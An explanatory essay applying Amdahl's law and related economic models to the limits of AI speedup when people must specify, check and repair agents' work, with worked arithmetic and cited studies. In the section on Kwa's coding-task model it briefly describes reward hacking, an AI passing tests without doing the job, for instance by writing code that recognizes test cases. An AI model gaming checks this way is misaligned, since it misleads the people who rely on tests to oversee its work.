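# Amdahl's law and the limit on AI speedup when people stay in the workflow

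## Amdahl's law and the ceiling on work that people must still do

In computer engineering, Amdahl's law is the rule that the part of a process that cannot be made faster limits how much faster the whole process can get. If a tenth of a program's running time cannot shrink, the program can never run more than ten times faster, however much engineers speed up the rest. Economists and AI researchers now apply the rule to work that people share with AI systems, because a person usually has to set the goal, review the result or approve it, and the time this takes limits the speedup in the same way.

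Suppose a task that used to take one person eight hours is handed to an agent, an AI system that works through a job of many steps without waiting for instructions at each one. The person spends 30 minutes writing the specification, the agent runs for 30 minutes, and the person then spends 90 minutes checking and repairing the result. The whole job takes 2.5 hours, a speedup of 3.2 times. If the agent delivered the same result instantly, the person's two hours of work would remain, and the speedup would be four times. This is the ceiling, the largest speedup possible if the AI's part took no time. Halving the time spent on checking and repair would help more than making the agent instant. With the original 30-minute agent and 45 minutes of checking and repair, the job would take 1.75 hours, a speedup of about 4.6 times.

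### Amdahl's argument and the formula

In the 1960s, computer designers disagreed about how to build faster machines. Some wanted to connect many processors to work on one problem. Gene Amdahl, then at IBM, defended the single fast processor in a short conference paper, *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*.

Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40 percent of the instructions computers executed in production went on "data management housekeeping", a fraction that had hardly changed in ten years. Housekeeping appeared sequential, with each step waiting for the one before, so extra processors could not share it. Amdahl thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve the housekeeping, but that cutting it to a third was highly improbable. Halving it would leave 20 percent of the original instructions and limit the speedup to five times,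 while cutting it to a third would leave about 13 percent and limit the speedup to a little over seven times. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times the sequential rate, and concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is "wasted unless it is accompanied by achievements in sequential processing rates" of nearly the same size.

The paper contains no equations, as the editors of a 2007 reprint pointed out. The formula that carries Amdahl's name came later, and it takes only a few steps. Let the old running time equal 1. A share p of that time becomes s times faster, and the remaining share, 1 − p, stays as it was. Then:

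new time = (1 − p) + p/s

speedup = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

As s grows without limit, p/s falls to zero, and the speedup approaches 1/(1 − p).

The overall speedup approaches that limit quickly at first and then very slowly. If 90 percent of a job can be accelerated, the limit is 10. Making that part 10 times faster speeds up the whole job 5.3 times, making it 100 times faster gives 9.2, and making it 1,000 times faster gives 9.9. When the accelerated part is small, the limit is low and further acceleration soon adds little. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in chip design, gives the example of a tool that writes candidate designs, a stage that takes 20 percent of the total time. A tool 20 times faster speeds up the whole process 1.235 times, and an infinitely fast one would speed it up 1.25 times.

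Amdahl guessed that typical programs would gain less from parallel hardware than the housekeeping argument alone implied. He thought housekeeping would likely take 25 percent of operations and that irregularities in the problem would force another 10 percent to run in sequence. That leaves about 65 percent for the parallel hardware, so the later formula gives a machine with 32 arithmetic units a speedup of roughly 2.7.

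Amdahl's law follows by algebra from the definition of a serial fraction, as *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) points out, so evidence cannot refute it the way it could refute a physical law. The open empirical questions are how large the slow share of the work is, whether that share stays the same size, and whether people keep doing the same work once part of it becomes faster.

### What belongs in the human share

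In Amdahl's law, the slow part is an unchanged piece of the old process. Delegating to an AI also creates new work, such as writing instructions for a program and finding mistakes in the AI's code. The human share must therefore include all the hours people still work, both old and new, divided by the hours the same output took before AI. The ceiling on speedup is one divided by this share. In the opening example, the human share is 2 hours out of 8, or 25 percent, so the ceiling is a fourfold speedup.

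An estimate based only on the old task can set the ceiling too high because it omits the human work that AI adds. Suppose that in the original eight hours the person spent one hour deciding what to produce and seven producing it. If AI can take over the seven hours, this estimate puts p at seven eighths and the ceiling at 8. Adding the hour and a half of checking and repair, which was not in the original eight hours, lowers the ceiling to less than half that. The human share can also exceed 1. If checking an AI's work takes longer than doing the job by hand, the ceiling is below 1 and AI slows the work down.

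The person's share of the time also depends on which version of the task is measured. In the new, 2.5-hour version, the person's two hours make up 80 percent of the time, and one divided by 0.8 is 1.25. This is the further speedup that a faster agent could still provide on top of the 3.2 times already achieved (3.2 × 1.25 = 4). Mathews (2026), in *Amdahl's law for AI agents*, a post on the blog of the software company Electric, states the bound as 1/H, where H is the fraction of the workflow that requires human judgment, so 40 percent gives a ceiling of 2.5. This is a ceiling on the total gain over working without AI only if the 40 percent refers to the hours the work took before agents arrived. A team that uses the percentage from its present, AI-assisted workflow will get a much lower number, and may conclude that AI has done little when it has already delivered most of the possible gain.

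Liang splits human effort into specification, verification, correction and decomposition (cutting a job into pieces that an agent can handle), and models each as growing in proportion to the size of the task. An agent cannot guess every intention, so a fixed fraction of decisions needs an instruction. Somebody has to inspect some fraction of the output, and errors accumulate at a steady rate. The human share is therefore the same for large and small tasks, and better agents reduce that share, but human effort still grows in proportion to task size. Liang acknowledges that this linearity follows almost directly from the assumptions. The model also predicts that human effort either stays proportional to task size or, if an agent can take over a task completely, stops growing with it, with no intermediate case. Liang considers this prediction the most likely to be wrong.

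Liang's arithmetic on reliability shows how much a better agent helps. If each step of a job succeeds with probability 99 percent, a job of 100 steps succeeds only 36.6 percent of the time. A person who wants each stretch of work between interventions to be at least 80 percent reliable has to step in every 22 steps. At 99.9 percent per step, they can wait 223 steps. The number of interventions is still proportional to the length of the job, but it is about a tenth as large. If interventions make up most of the human share, the ceiling on speedup rises nearly tenfold.

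People can also reduce the human share by writing their judgments down. Liang's assumption that somebody must inspect the output fails where a machine can do the checking, as with mathematical proofs or code that comes with tests. Mathews describes a change to a communication protocol that an agent made across 67 files, including client libraries in ten programming languages, in 20 to 30 minutes. Automated tests saved a person hours of checking, and Mathews spent a few minutes on review. This is one favorable anecdote from a company with an interest in agents, and it concerns work that is unusually easy to test for correctness. Mathews also observes that teams seldom keep the savings, because they take on harder projects that require new decisions, and the human share rises again.

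Amdahl had seen the same thing in hardware, where designers had overcome one obstacle after another, though with difficulty: "If it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks." A ceiling computed from today's human share of the work therefore limits what faster AI can do only while the division of labor stays the same, and it can't be used to predict how fast that division will change.

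### Elapsed time, human hours and output

"Speedup" can mean a reduction in elapsed time, a reduction in human hours, or an increase in daily output. In the opening example, elapsed time fell from 8 hours to 2.5, a factor of 3.2. Human hours fell from 8 to 2, a factor of 4, because the person was free while the agent ran. Daily output depends on how the person uses that free half hour. Someone who waits finishes 3.2 tasks in eight hours, while someone who writes the next specification during the wait finishes four.

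That second person does not make any single task finish sooner. When two tasks are interleaved, the first is still ready after 2.5 hours, but the second has to wait until the first has been checked, so it takes 3.5 hours from the start of its specification to delivery. Output per day can therefore rise even though some tasks take longer.

Amdahl's formula can understate the elapsed-time gains from an AI that is fast but not instantaneous, because people's work and the AI's work can overlap. The formula adds the times for the two parts, which assumes that one stops before the other starts. If they run side by side, the longer one sets the total time. Amdahl considered this case in 1967. He concluded that if housekeeping ran on a separate processor, the processor handling the rest of the problem could be only three to four times as fast before the housekeeping limited the overall speed. *Between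 Spark and Silicon* describes the general case using the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Overlapping the writing of a design with its verification can shorten that chain even though the total work is the same. A faster generator may save no time if its output was already ready before a scheduled review.

Adding people can lower a task's minimum elapsed time, but not the human hours it requires. Three reviewers who split a 90-minute check may finish it in little more than 30 minutes, which brings the whole task below its apparent two-hour minimum. They still spend a combined 90 minutes, probably more with coordination. The speedup limit of one divided by the human share therefore holds firmly for output per human hour. It holds for elapsed time only when one person, or one chain of people who wait for each other, does the human part.

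When many agents share one reviewer, adding agents can even slow the work down. Mathews cites a result from queueing theory, by way of the product-development writer Donald Reinertsen, that the queue in front of a single server grows steeply as the server approaches full use. If the queue at 50 percent use is set to 1, it is 4 at 80 percent, 9 at 90 percent and 19 at 95 percent. A reviewer with five agents at work receives results five times as often as with one, but each check takes as long as before, so every result waits longer. Something similar happened at the AI company Anthropic, where human code review became a new bottleneck, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*.

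The best-known reply to Amdahl is based on output. John Gustafson's colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran three scientific programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The sequential part took 0.4 to 0.8 percent of the time. Amdahl's formula limits the speedup to roughly 200 at the lower share and 110 at the higher. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), Gustafson reported speedups of 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016.

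The explanation is that nobody buys a thousand processors to run last year's problem in a thousandth of the time. Users pick a finer grid or more time steps until the run fills the time they are willing to wait. The parallel part of the work grows with the machine, while the sequential part, such as loading the program, stays about the same. Gustafson therefore held the running time constant instead of the problem. Let s′ and p′ be the sequential and parallel shares of time on the new machine, with N processors. A single processor would need s′ + p′N to do the same enlarged job, so:

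scaled speedup = s′ + p′N

With s′ at 0.4 percent and N at 1,024, this formula gives a speedup of about 1,020. Amdahl's formula gives the same result if we use the sequential share of the enlarged job on a single processor, about 0.0004 percent. The two formulas are arithmetically equivalent, but people using them hold different quantities fixed.

For work with AI, Gustafson's reply applies only where the human part is like loading a program, done once however much the AI then produces. A specification for a change to 67 files may take little longer to write than one for ten, and a good test suite checks the extra files without more human work. Reading the output, however, takes longer as the output grows. In the opening example, a person who uses the gain to do four tasks a day must write four specifications and carry out four checks, so the human work grows in proportion to the output.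 Output per human hour stays at four times the old level, which is the ceiling.

### Moving freed time to other work

Most jobs mix work that AI accelerates with work that it doesn't, and people can change the mix. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives the example of a software engineer who splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and pull requests (proposed code changes). Each takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of both. AI then doubles the speed of writing pull requests but not documents. The same work now takes six hours, a speedup of 1.33 times, which is what Amdahl's formula gives for p = 0.5 and s = 2. But the engineer keeps working eight hours, still split evenly, and produces four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken twelve hours without AI, so the speedup is 1.5 times, which matches Gustafson's formula.

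The gain in value lies between 1.33 and 1.5, by a result that *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves for a person who uses time as well as possible. With AI, the engineer could produce a third more of the old mix, so the mix the engineer picks must be worth at least that much. Before AI, the engineer could have produced two thirds of the new output in eight hours but chose a different mix. The old day was therefore worth at least two thirds of the new one, and the gain cannot exceed 1.5. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, the gain is 1.41.

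The gap between the two bounds widens as AI gets faster. When AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, METR's range runs from 1.67 to 3, with 2.24 for the square-root measure of value. The extreme case is what METR calls Cadillac tasks, which people take on only because AI has made them quick. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives the example of spending five minutes a day on AI-written literature reviews that would each have taken eight hours by hand. Measured by time saved, this looks like sixteen hours of work in one day. But the reviews were evidently not worth eight hours to anyone, or somebody would already have been writing them, so time saved on new work can overstate the gain by any amount. All these inequalities assume that people know how much AI helps them and allocate their hours accordingly, and METR lists this assumption among the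 practical difficulties.

Where the gain falls between the bounds depends on how well more of one kind of work makes up for less of the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). When σ is zero, people need the two kinds in fixed proportions. In a METR note, Thomas Kwa compares such strong complements to left and right shoes, where doubling the number of one barely helps. More generally, when σ is below one, people mostly need both kinds. Butter and margarine are close substitutes, with σ well above one.

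The standard model writes total output Y in terms of the quantity x of accelerated work and the quantity y of everything else, with a weight w for their relative importance:

Y = [w x^r + (1 − w) y^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

A person with a fixed number of hours splits them so as to make Y as large as possible. Let b be the share of time that went to x before AI, and let AI then make x faster by a factor g. The best split changes in a simple way: the ratio of hours on x to hours on y gets multiplied by g^(σ−1). Putting the new split back into Y and dividing by the old output gives the overall gain U:

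U = [b g^(σ−1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ = 0, the exponents become −1 and the expression reduces to 1 / [(1 − b) + b/g], which is Amdahl's formula with b for p and g for s. The law is thus the special case in which neither kind of work can substitute for the other.

For any σ below one, the exponent on g is negative. As g grows without limit, the term with g vanishes, and the gain approaches a ceiling:

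ceiling = (1 − b)^(−1/(1−σ))

At σ = 1 the formula has to be taken as a limit, U = g^b, which grows slowly but without bound. With half the time spent on accelerated work, a hundredfold acceleration gives a tenfold gain. The gain grows faster when σ is above 1, so it has no ceiling when σ is 1 or more.

The table shows the ceiling for three sizes of the untouched share, 1 − b, as a multiple of output before AI.

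| Share of time on work AI leaves untouched | σ = 0 (Amdahl) | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 25 percent | 4 | 6.3 | 16 |
| 10 percent | 10 | 21.5 | 100 |

The ceiling depends strongly on σ and combines two effects. First, when x becomes free, people put all their hours into y. If y took half the day before, they now produce twice as much of it, and with fixed proportions (σ = 0) output doubles. Second, when σ is above 0, an unlimited supply of x makes up for some of the scarcity of y. At σ = 0.5, this doubles output again. If people can't change jobs, for example because programmers can't work as reviewers, the hours spent on y stay the same and only the second effect remains. The ceiling then drops to (1 − b)^(−σ/(1−σ)). With b = 0.5, that is 1.26 instead of 2.5 when σ = 0.25, and there is no gain when σ = 0.

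Gains also approach the high ceilings only at very large accelerations. In the bottom row, accelerated work takes up 90 percent of the time. If AI makes that work ten times faster, the gain is 5.3 for σ = 0 and 6.8 for σ = 0.5, a difference of less than a third, although the ceilings differ by a factor of ten. At a hundredfold acceleration, the gains are 9.2 and 28. For small accelerations, σ hardly matters. Cunningham calculates that doubling the speed of work that fills 10 percent of the time raises output by 5.3 percent with fixed proportions and by 7.2 percent at σ = 1.

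In such cases, it matters more whether the 10 percent was measured before or after AI was adopted. Assuming tasks are done in fixed proportions, if the work took a tenth of the day before AI, doing it five times faster raises output by 8.7 percent. If it takes a tenth of the day with AI, it used to take more than a third, and the gain is 40 percent.

Cunningham notes that σ can be worked out from people's time shares before and after AI, provided they choose their hours sensibly. Suppose half of a person's time went to a kind of work that AI then made ten times faster. That work would shrink to 9 percent of the person's time if σ were zero, and to 24 percent if it were 0.5. Its share would stay at half if σ were one, and rise to 91 percent if it were two. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) directly estimate a low elasticity for software, 0.25 between AI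 and human effort.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds the same ceiling in a model of AI research with a fixed staff, where the untouched share is the share of research tasks that only humans can do. With Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 and a tenth of the tasks left to humans, the ceiling is about 370 times the original research output. In this model, a more capable AI raises the ceiling by taking over more tasks, but research output approaches it only as the supply of AI labor grows.

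Numbers like 370 are somewhat suspect because the formula treats σ as constant from the first small speedup to an infinite one. Cunningham warns against this when time savings are large, and would prefer to trace how the time people spend on a task changes as it gets steadily quicker to do. The ceiling is the limit of that curve at infinite speedup, where nobody has observations.

### Checked work inside the formula

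The table assumes that g can grow without limit. This requires the accelerated tasks to need no human time, as in autonomous work, which an AI completes and puts to use without a person reviewing it. Most of what people now delegate is checked work, which a person must review or approve before it is used. If a person must still spend a fraction h of a checked task's original time on it, the task can be sped up by at most 1/h, however fast the AI is. In the opening example, h is 25 percent, so g cannot exceed 4.

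Put g = 4 into the formula and the ceilings come down sharply.

| Share of time on work AI leaves untouched | σ = 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 25 percent | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 10 percent | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Changing the elasticity moved the bottom row of the earlier table from 10 to 100, but here it moves the bottom row only from 3.1 to 3.3. When checking takes a quarter of the old time, people's ability to shift their hours makes little difference. The first column is again one divided by the human share, now for the whole job. Half the day is unchanged and a quarter of the other half goes to instructing and checking, so people still work 62.5 percent of the old hours, and one divided by 0.625 is 1.6.

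Checking also limits the gain when σ is one or more, where the formula set no limit because g could grow without bound. The overall gain cannot exceed g at any elasticity, because g is the gain a person would get by dropping all other work for the accelerated kind. Checking caps g at 1/h, so the overall gain cannot exceed 1/h either. In the example that limit is 4, however easily one kind of work can replace the other.

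People can raise that limit by reading less. If the person in the example checked and repaired only one result in ten, chosen at random, and used the other nine unread, checking and repair would average 9 minutes a task instead of 90. Adding the 30 minutes of specification gives 39 minutes of human time against the original eight hours, a ceiling of about 12. But the nine unread results would still contain errors that the person would have repaired, and those results are counted as finished work in the formula.

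## One task given to an agent: instructing, waiting, checking and repairing

A person who uses an agent's output without reading it saves checking time but has to deal with any errors later. Thomas Kwa compares these two effects in a simple model of a single coding task.

### The time terms in a coding task

In Kwa's model the person instructs the AI, waits while it generates code, then checks and lightly revises the result. Sometimes the person rejects the result and writes the code by hand after all. Let T be the time the person would need without AI, P the time spent on instructions, G the AI's generation time, C the checking time and f the fraction of attempts the person rejects outright. Then:

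speedup = T / (P + G + C + f·T)

C includes any revision needed to make the code as free of bugs as the person's own. The formula leaves out review by colleagues, bugs that get past the person's check, and work the person couldn't have done.

In the eight-hour task from the previous section, T is 480 minutes, P and G are 30 minutes each, and C is 90. If no attempt ever fails, the speedup is 3.2, as before. If one attempt in ten is useless, the average task takes 48 minutes longer, which is more than the agent's running time, and the speedup drops to 2.4. Failures also cap the speedup at 1/f, so with one failure in ten it could never pass 10, even if every other term were zero.

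In what Kwa calls the autonomous regime, the person stops reading the code and accepts the risk of bugs. The term b·B replaces C, where b is the added probability of a costly bug compared with code the person would have written, and B is the cost of such a bug, including lost revenue, damage to other projects and the time to fix it. B can be much larger than T. Suppose b is 5 percent. If B is eight hours, the expected loss is 24 minutes, and skipping the 90-minute check raises the speedup from 2.4 to 3.6. If B is a 40-hour week, the expected loss is two hours, and skipping the check lowers the speedup to 2.1. Skipping the check leaves the speedup unchanged when B is 30 hours.

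Kwa's remaining regime covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, because good tests already exist or because other AIs can do the checking. Bugs then get through only by reward hacking, where the AI satisfies the check without doing the job, for instance by writing code that recognizes the test cases. The expected loss is r·B, where r is the probability of such a hack. The table uses 1 percent for r and leaves the other numbers unchanged. In the "instant agent" columns, G is zero.

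| How the person accepts the code | Speedup, 8-hour bug | Instant agent | Speedup, 40-hour bug | Instant agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all of it | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Uses it unread | 3.6 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Relies on tests | 4.3 | 5.8 | 3.6 | 4.7 |

With the 40-hour bug, switching from reading to tests helps more than making the agent instant. The table also understates the benefit of tests a little. Kwa points out that a verifier shortens the instructions, because the AI can use it to work out what the person wants, and that several attempts can run in parallel. If P falls to 15 minutes and G to 10, the speedup for that bug rises from 3.6 to 4.9, and half of the remaining time comes from failed attempts. If the agent can also retry until the tests pass, so that only one task in fifty comes back to the person, the speedup is about 8.

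Kwa expected speedups above five on whole projects only if tasks were easy to verify and reward hacking was rare, if both instructions and generation became much faster than in Kwa's own work, or if AI wrote better code than people. In that last case, b is negative. If the AI's code had a serious bug 2 percentage points less often than the person's, and each such bug took 40 hours to deal with, using the AI's code unread would save an expected 48 minutes, and the speedup in the example would be 8. Small tasks are harder to speed up. If an expert can fix something in 20 minutes, five minutes of instruction and five of waiting limit the speedup to two, even without any checking.

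Firms could also pay to make b smaller, until nobody needed to read the output. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that this often isn't worth the money. More data, larger models and more training improve accuracy with diminishing returns, so the last few percentage points can cost far more than all the earlier ones. The cheapest arrangement is then an AI that handles part of a task and people who do the rest. They calibrated this on 420 computer-vision tasks and found that about 11 percent of the pay going to such tasks was worth automating for individual firms, mostly by partial automation. When one system serves every firm that has the task, the firms share the fixed costs, and the systems worth buying automate most of the task. Their claim that language models follow the same cost curve is an extrapolation.

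### Why instructions grow with the task

Kwa's formula is about a task of one size. In Liang's model, human effort grows with the task, partly because of what Liang calls novelty. A fraction ν (nu) of a task's E decisions are novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants, and the person has to supply those. Adding the checking, correcting and decomposing gives:

human effort = (ν + checking + correcting + decomposing) × E

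At ν = 0.3, a task of 1,000 decisions needs 300 instructions and a task of 2,000 needs 600. A better agent only lowers the numbers inside the brackets. Effort stops growing with the task only if all four reach zero, so a novel fraction of zero is necessary but not sufficient.

Liang simulated this for tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions, with four kinds of agent and 50 runs at each size. Human effort grew in proportion to task size in every case, with fitted exponents between 0.999 and 1.004. This was almost inevitable because the program assigns the same expected effort to every decision, and Liang does not present the runs as proof of the model.

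The simulations show which part of the human effort a better agent removes. Splitting the totals using Liang's parameters gives the following amounts per decision, where 1 is the effort of specifying one decision.

| Agent and task | Instructing | Checking | Correcting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent novel | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 30 percent novel | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
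| 80 percent novel | 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.14 | 1.99 |
| 30 percent novel, more capable agent | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The more capable agent makes fewer errors and catches 80 percent of those it makes. The person does almost no correcting, and five sixths of their remaining effort goes to instructing. If making a decision by hand takes as much effort as specifying it, the totals are the human shares of the work, and the ceilings on speedup are 2.6, 1.2, 0.5 and 2.8. The last ceiling cannot pass 3.3 while 30 percent of the decisions still need the person, however good the agent gets at execution.

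Liang uses a total above 1 to explain the result of a 2025 METR trial. Sixteen experienced developers did 246 tasks in code they knew well, and AI tools made them 19 percent slower, although they believed they were 20 percent faster. Nobody measured how novel the tasks were, so the trial is consistent with Liang's explanation but doesn't test it. The AI tools it used are also now old.

The proportionality rests on five assumptions, and Liang considers what happens if each one fails. Two of them look safe. One is that every decision is either novel or routine. This is crude, but any fixed chance that a decision will need the person gives the same growth. The other is that people know what they want before they start. Often they don't, which only adds to their work. Suppose someone gives an agent $10,000 and asks for an app that earns $100,000 a year. The instruction seems complete until the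 agent proposes an app that is legally dubious or will collapse after six months, and the person realizes they don't want that.

The assumption that decisions are independent is weaker. One high-level instruction can settle many later choices, as seems to have happened in the 67-file change Mathews described. Liang expects this to reduce the effort by a constant factor, possibly a large one, and concedes that the effort might grow somewhat less than proportionally.

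Replacing human inspection with tests or proofs can greatly reduce human effort. In one of Liang's formulas, automatic checking lets the agent settle four fifths of the novel decisions by trial and error. If 30 percent of decisions are novel, human effort per decision then falls from 0.37 to 0.08. The effort still grows with the size of the task, because the agent can't learn what the person wanted just from a test that rejects a wrong answer.

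Liang thinks the framework is most likely to fail because of its remaining assumption, that the agent doesn't learn during a task. If the chance of needing an instruction fell as 1/t, where t counts the decisions so far, 1,000 decisions would need about 7.5 instructions instead of 300. If it fell as 1/√t, they would need about 62. Liang argues that no current system learns like this, since agents add to their context during a task but do not update their weights. But weight updates may not be necessary, since an agent that wrote down each correction and applied it to later cases would get some of the benefit without them. A record of how often people step in on short and long tasks would show how large that benefit is.

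### Checking once at the end of a chain

Liang assumes that checking grows with the output, but in Demirer, Horton and colleagues' *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) it doesn't have to. Their model treats a job as an ordered sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand or have an AI do it and check the result. The AI can also do several steps in a row, passing each result straight to the next step, so that the person checks only the last one. Demirer, Horton and colleagues call this an AI chain. For example, a data scientist might define a question, have an AI fetch the data, run the analysis and draft the report, then read the draft and present it.

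Chaining saves checks and raises the risk of failure, because every step in the chain has to succeed. If managing one attempt takes t minutes and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁ to qₙ, the person repeats the attempt until it works, and the expected times are:

checked step by step: t/q₁ + t/q₂ + … + t/qₙ

checked once: t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

If each of three steps takes ten minutes and succeeds 90 percent of the time, chaining them cuts the person's time from 33 minutes to 14. At a 50 percent success rate, chaining raises it from 60 minutes to 80. Chaining breaks even at a success rate per step of about 58 percent for three steps and 77 percent for ten.

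The speedup also depends on the order of the steps. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take 5 units of time by hand and 1 unit to manage with AI. The AI always succeeds on the five easy steps but only one time in ten on the five hard ones, so people do the hard ones by hand. If easy and hard steps alternate, each easy step needs its own check and the job takes 30 units instead of 50, a speedup of 1.67. If the easy steps all come first, one check covers them and the job takes 26 units, a speedup of 1.92. Even if the easy steps took no time, the hard steps would limit the speedup to 2.

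A chain works only if every step does, so chaining becomes worthwhile only above some level of reliability, and the gains from better AI arrive in jumps. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps, one short, skilled and hard for AI, the other long, unskilled and easy for AI. They measure AI quality as the probability of success on a step of standard difficulty. Below a quality of 0.25, the firm uses no AI and production costs 18. From 0.25 to 0.77, a worker uses AI on the easy step, and the cost gradually falls to about 12.5. Above 0.77, the firm chains both steps under one less skilled worker, and the cost falls to 4.2 at a quality of 0.9 and to 2 at perfect quality.

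These costs are wages, and the comparison changes when it is made in hours. At a quality of 0.77, with the same numbers, the chain takes about 6.2 units of working time, against 3.3 for the arrangement it replaces, because the worker has to repeat the attempt so often. The firm gains only because that worker is cheaper. The chain starts to save human hours at a quality of about 0.85. A firm can therefore have good reason to switch to a chain that raises the human share.

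The model also assumes, contrary to Liang, that reading the report takes the same time whether the AI only wrote it or also fetched the data behind it, and that the reader always notices errors in earlier steps. This is reasonable for work whose errors show in the final product. But a plausible report built on the wrong table of data would get through, and the model would again need Kwa's term for costly bugs.

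Demirer and colleagues tested three predictions about where people use AI. They took about 18,000 tasks in 872 occupations from O\*NET, the US government's database of what jobs involve, and marked a task as AI-executed if it appears in Anthropic's data on conversations with its model Claude. They used GPT-5-mini, a language model, to put each occupation's tasks in a likely working order.

The first prediction is that AI-executed tasks cluster. They came in runs averaging 1.45 consecutive tasks, with 2.1 runs per occupation. The runs were longer and fewer than in almost all of 1,000 random reshufflings of the task order and 1,000 random reassignments of the AI labels.

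The second prediction is that people use AI less when the tasks it could speed up are scattered. History teachers, sales engineers and firefighting supervisors each have 25 tasks, of which AI could speed up 32 percent, but people hand a larger share to AI in occupations where those tasks are grouped together. Across all occupations, a rise of 0.1 in an index of scatter, which has a maximum of 1, was associated with a fall of 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points in the share of tasks done with AI. This held when the index counted tasks that need extra software around the AI. With a stricter count, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

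The third prediction, which comes closest to the mechanism, concerns neighboring tasks. Comparing similar tasks in different occupations, Demirer and colleagues found that a task was 12 percentage points more likely to be done by AI if the task just before it was, and also 12 points more likely if the task just after it was. Within the same detailed type of work, these figures fell to 5 and 4 points. Tasks two places away made no difference.

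They do not present these patterns as causal. A language model generated the task order, and different prompts produced orders that overlapped but did not match. People who use Claude for one task may also keep using it for whatever they do next. They also did not observe how often people checked or how long checking took. The data support the claim that AI use spreads between adjacent steps, but do not show whether this cuts the human share as much as the model implies.

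### Running several agents at once

In Kwa's formula, the person has nothing to do only during generation time. If they can fill that time with other tasks, the agent's speed hardly affects their output. Suppose each task takes h hours of the person's time and a hours of the agent's. A person who waits for the agent finishes one task every h + a hours, while a person who always has another task ready finishes one every h hours. Always having another task ready requires about 1 + a/h tasks in progress.

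In the running example, where h is two hours, overlapping allowed four tasks a day. If the agent needed four hours per task instead of half an hour, a person who waited for each task to finish would complete 1.3 a day, while keeping three tasks in progress would bring the total back to four. Overlapping can fully make up for a slow agent, but it can't raise output above four tasks a day, because each task still takes two hours of instructing and checking. A fourth agent would only add to the results waiting for the reviewer.

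Switching between tasks also takes time. If picking up a task again takes ten minutes of rereading, the person's time per task rises to 130 minutes and output falls from 4 to 3.7 tasks a day. If it takes 30 minutes, overlapping half-hour runs no longer increases output. With four-hour runs and the same 30 minutes of rereading, overlapping still allows 3.2 tasks a day instead of 1.3. Overlapping is mostly worth it for agents that run for a long time.

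Adding people also adds coordination work. Liang models a team in which everyone works with agents and must fit their work together with everyone else's, which gets harder as the agents produce more. For a job of 5,000 decisions, the fastest team without AI has 100 people and takes 100 units of time. With agents that cut human effort per decision to a tenth, the fastest team has 18 people and takes 55 units, so the job gets done less than twice as fast. These figures rest on assumptions about how much time coordination takes, but the direction of the result is believable.

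### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, checking can take a great deal of effort or very little, and recent work with AI has examples of both. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) settled a question open since 2012 about AdaBoost, a learning algorithm that keeps shifting weight toward the training examples it gets wrong. The paper gives a counterexample showing that those weights don't always end up in a repeating cycle. The counterexample came out of about two weeks of work with GPT-5.4 Pro, which attempted proofs, and Claude Opus 4.6, which criticized them and suggested new directions.

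GPT-5.4 Pro took 29 minutes per response on average and around two hours at the longest, so while waiting Wang ran several directions in parallel and had Claude summarize earlier attempts. The model's thinking time added up to 64 hours. Checking the result then took over a month, because the argument was long and intricate, its presentation was full of gaps, and asking the models to criticize their own solution did not catch every error. Checking would have taken just as long even if the models had answered instantly. Wang still considers this far less work than finding the proof unaided, but it is a single project with no comparison group.

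Later sessions with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra shortened the checking by simplifying the proof. They shrank the counterexample from 10³⁰ training examples to 2,500 and halved the number of regions to verify. A better model can thus reduce the human share of the work by producing output that is easier to read. Wang also made the checking safer by having a computer verify sixteen finite statements with exact arithmetic, in two implementations. Both implementations follow the same specification, so neither would catch a mistake in it, and people still had to read the reasoning that connects the statements.

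Lean, a programming language for proofs, can also take over that reading. Once someone has written a theorem and its proof in Lean, the software checks every step. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), this reduces the need for repeated manual checking in a field where no one can personally verify every result. AI can now write the Lean code too. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system from the startup Axiom that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and looks for a proof. A separate program checks each step, and people then write the explanation.

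People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, which can be much quicker than reading a proof. If this took ten minutes instead of the 90 minutes of checking and repair in the running example, the person's time would fall from two hours to 40 minutes and the ceiling on speedup would rise from 4 to 12. The person would spend most of those 40 minutes on instructions, as in Liang's model.

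In October 2026, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Nobody had to solve the failed problems by hand afterwards, so Kwa's failure term is zero, and nearly all the human work is choosing problems and checking answers.

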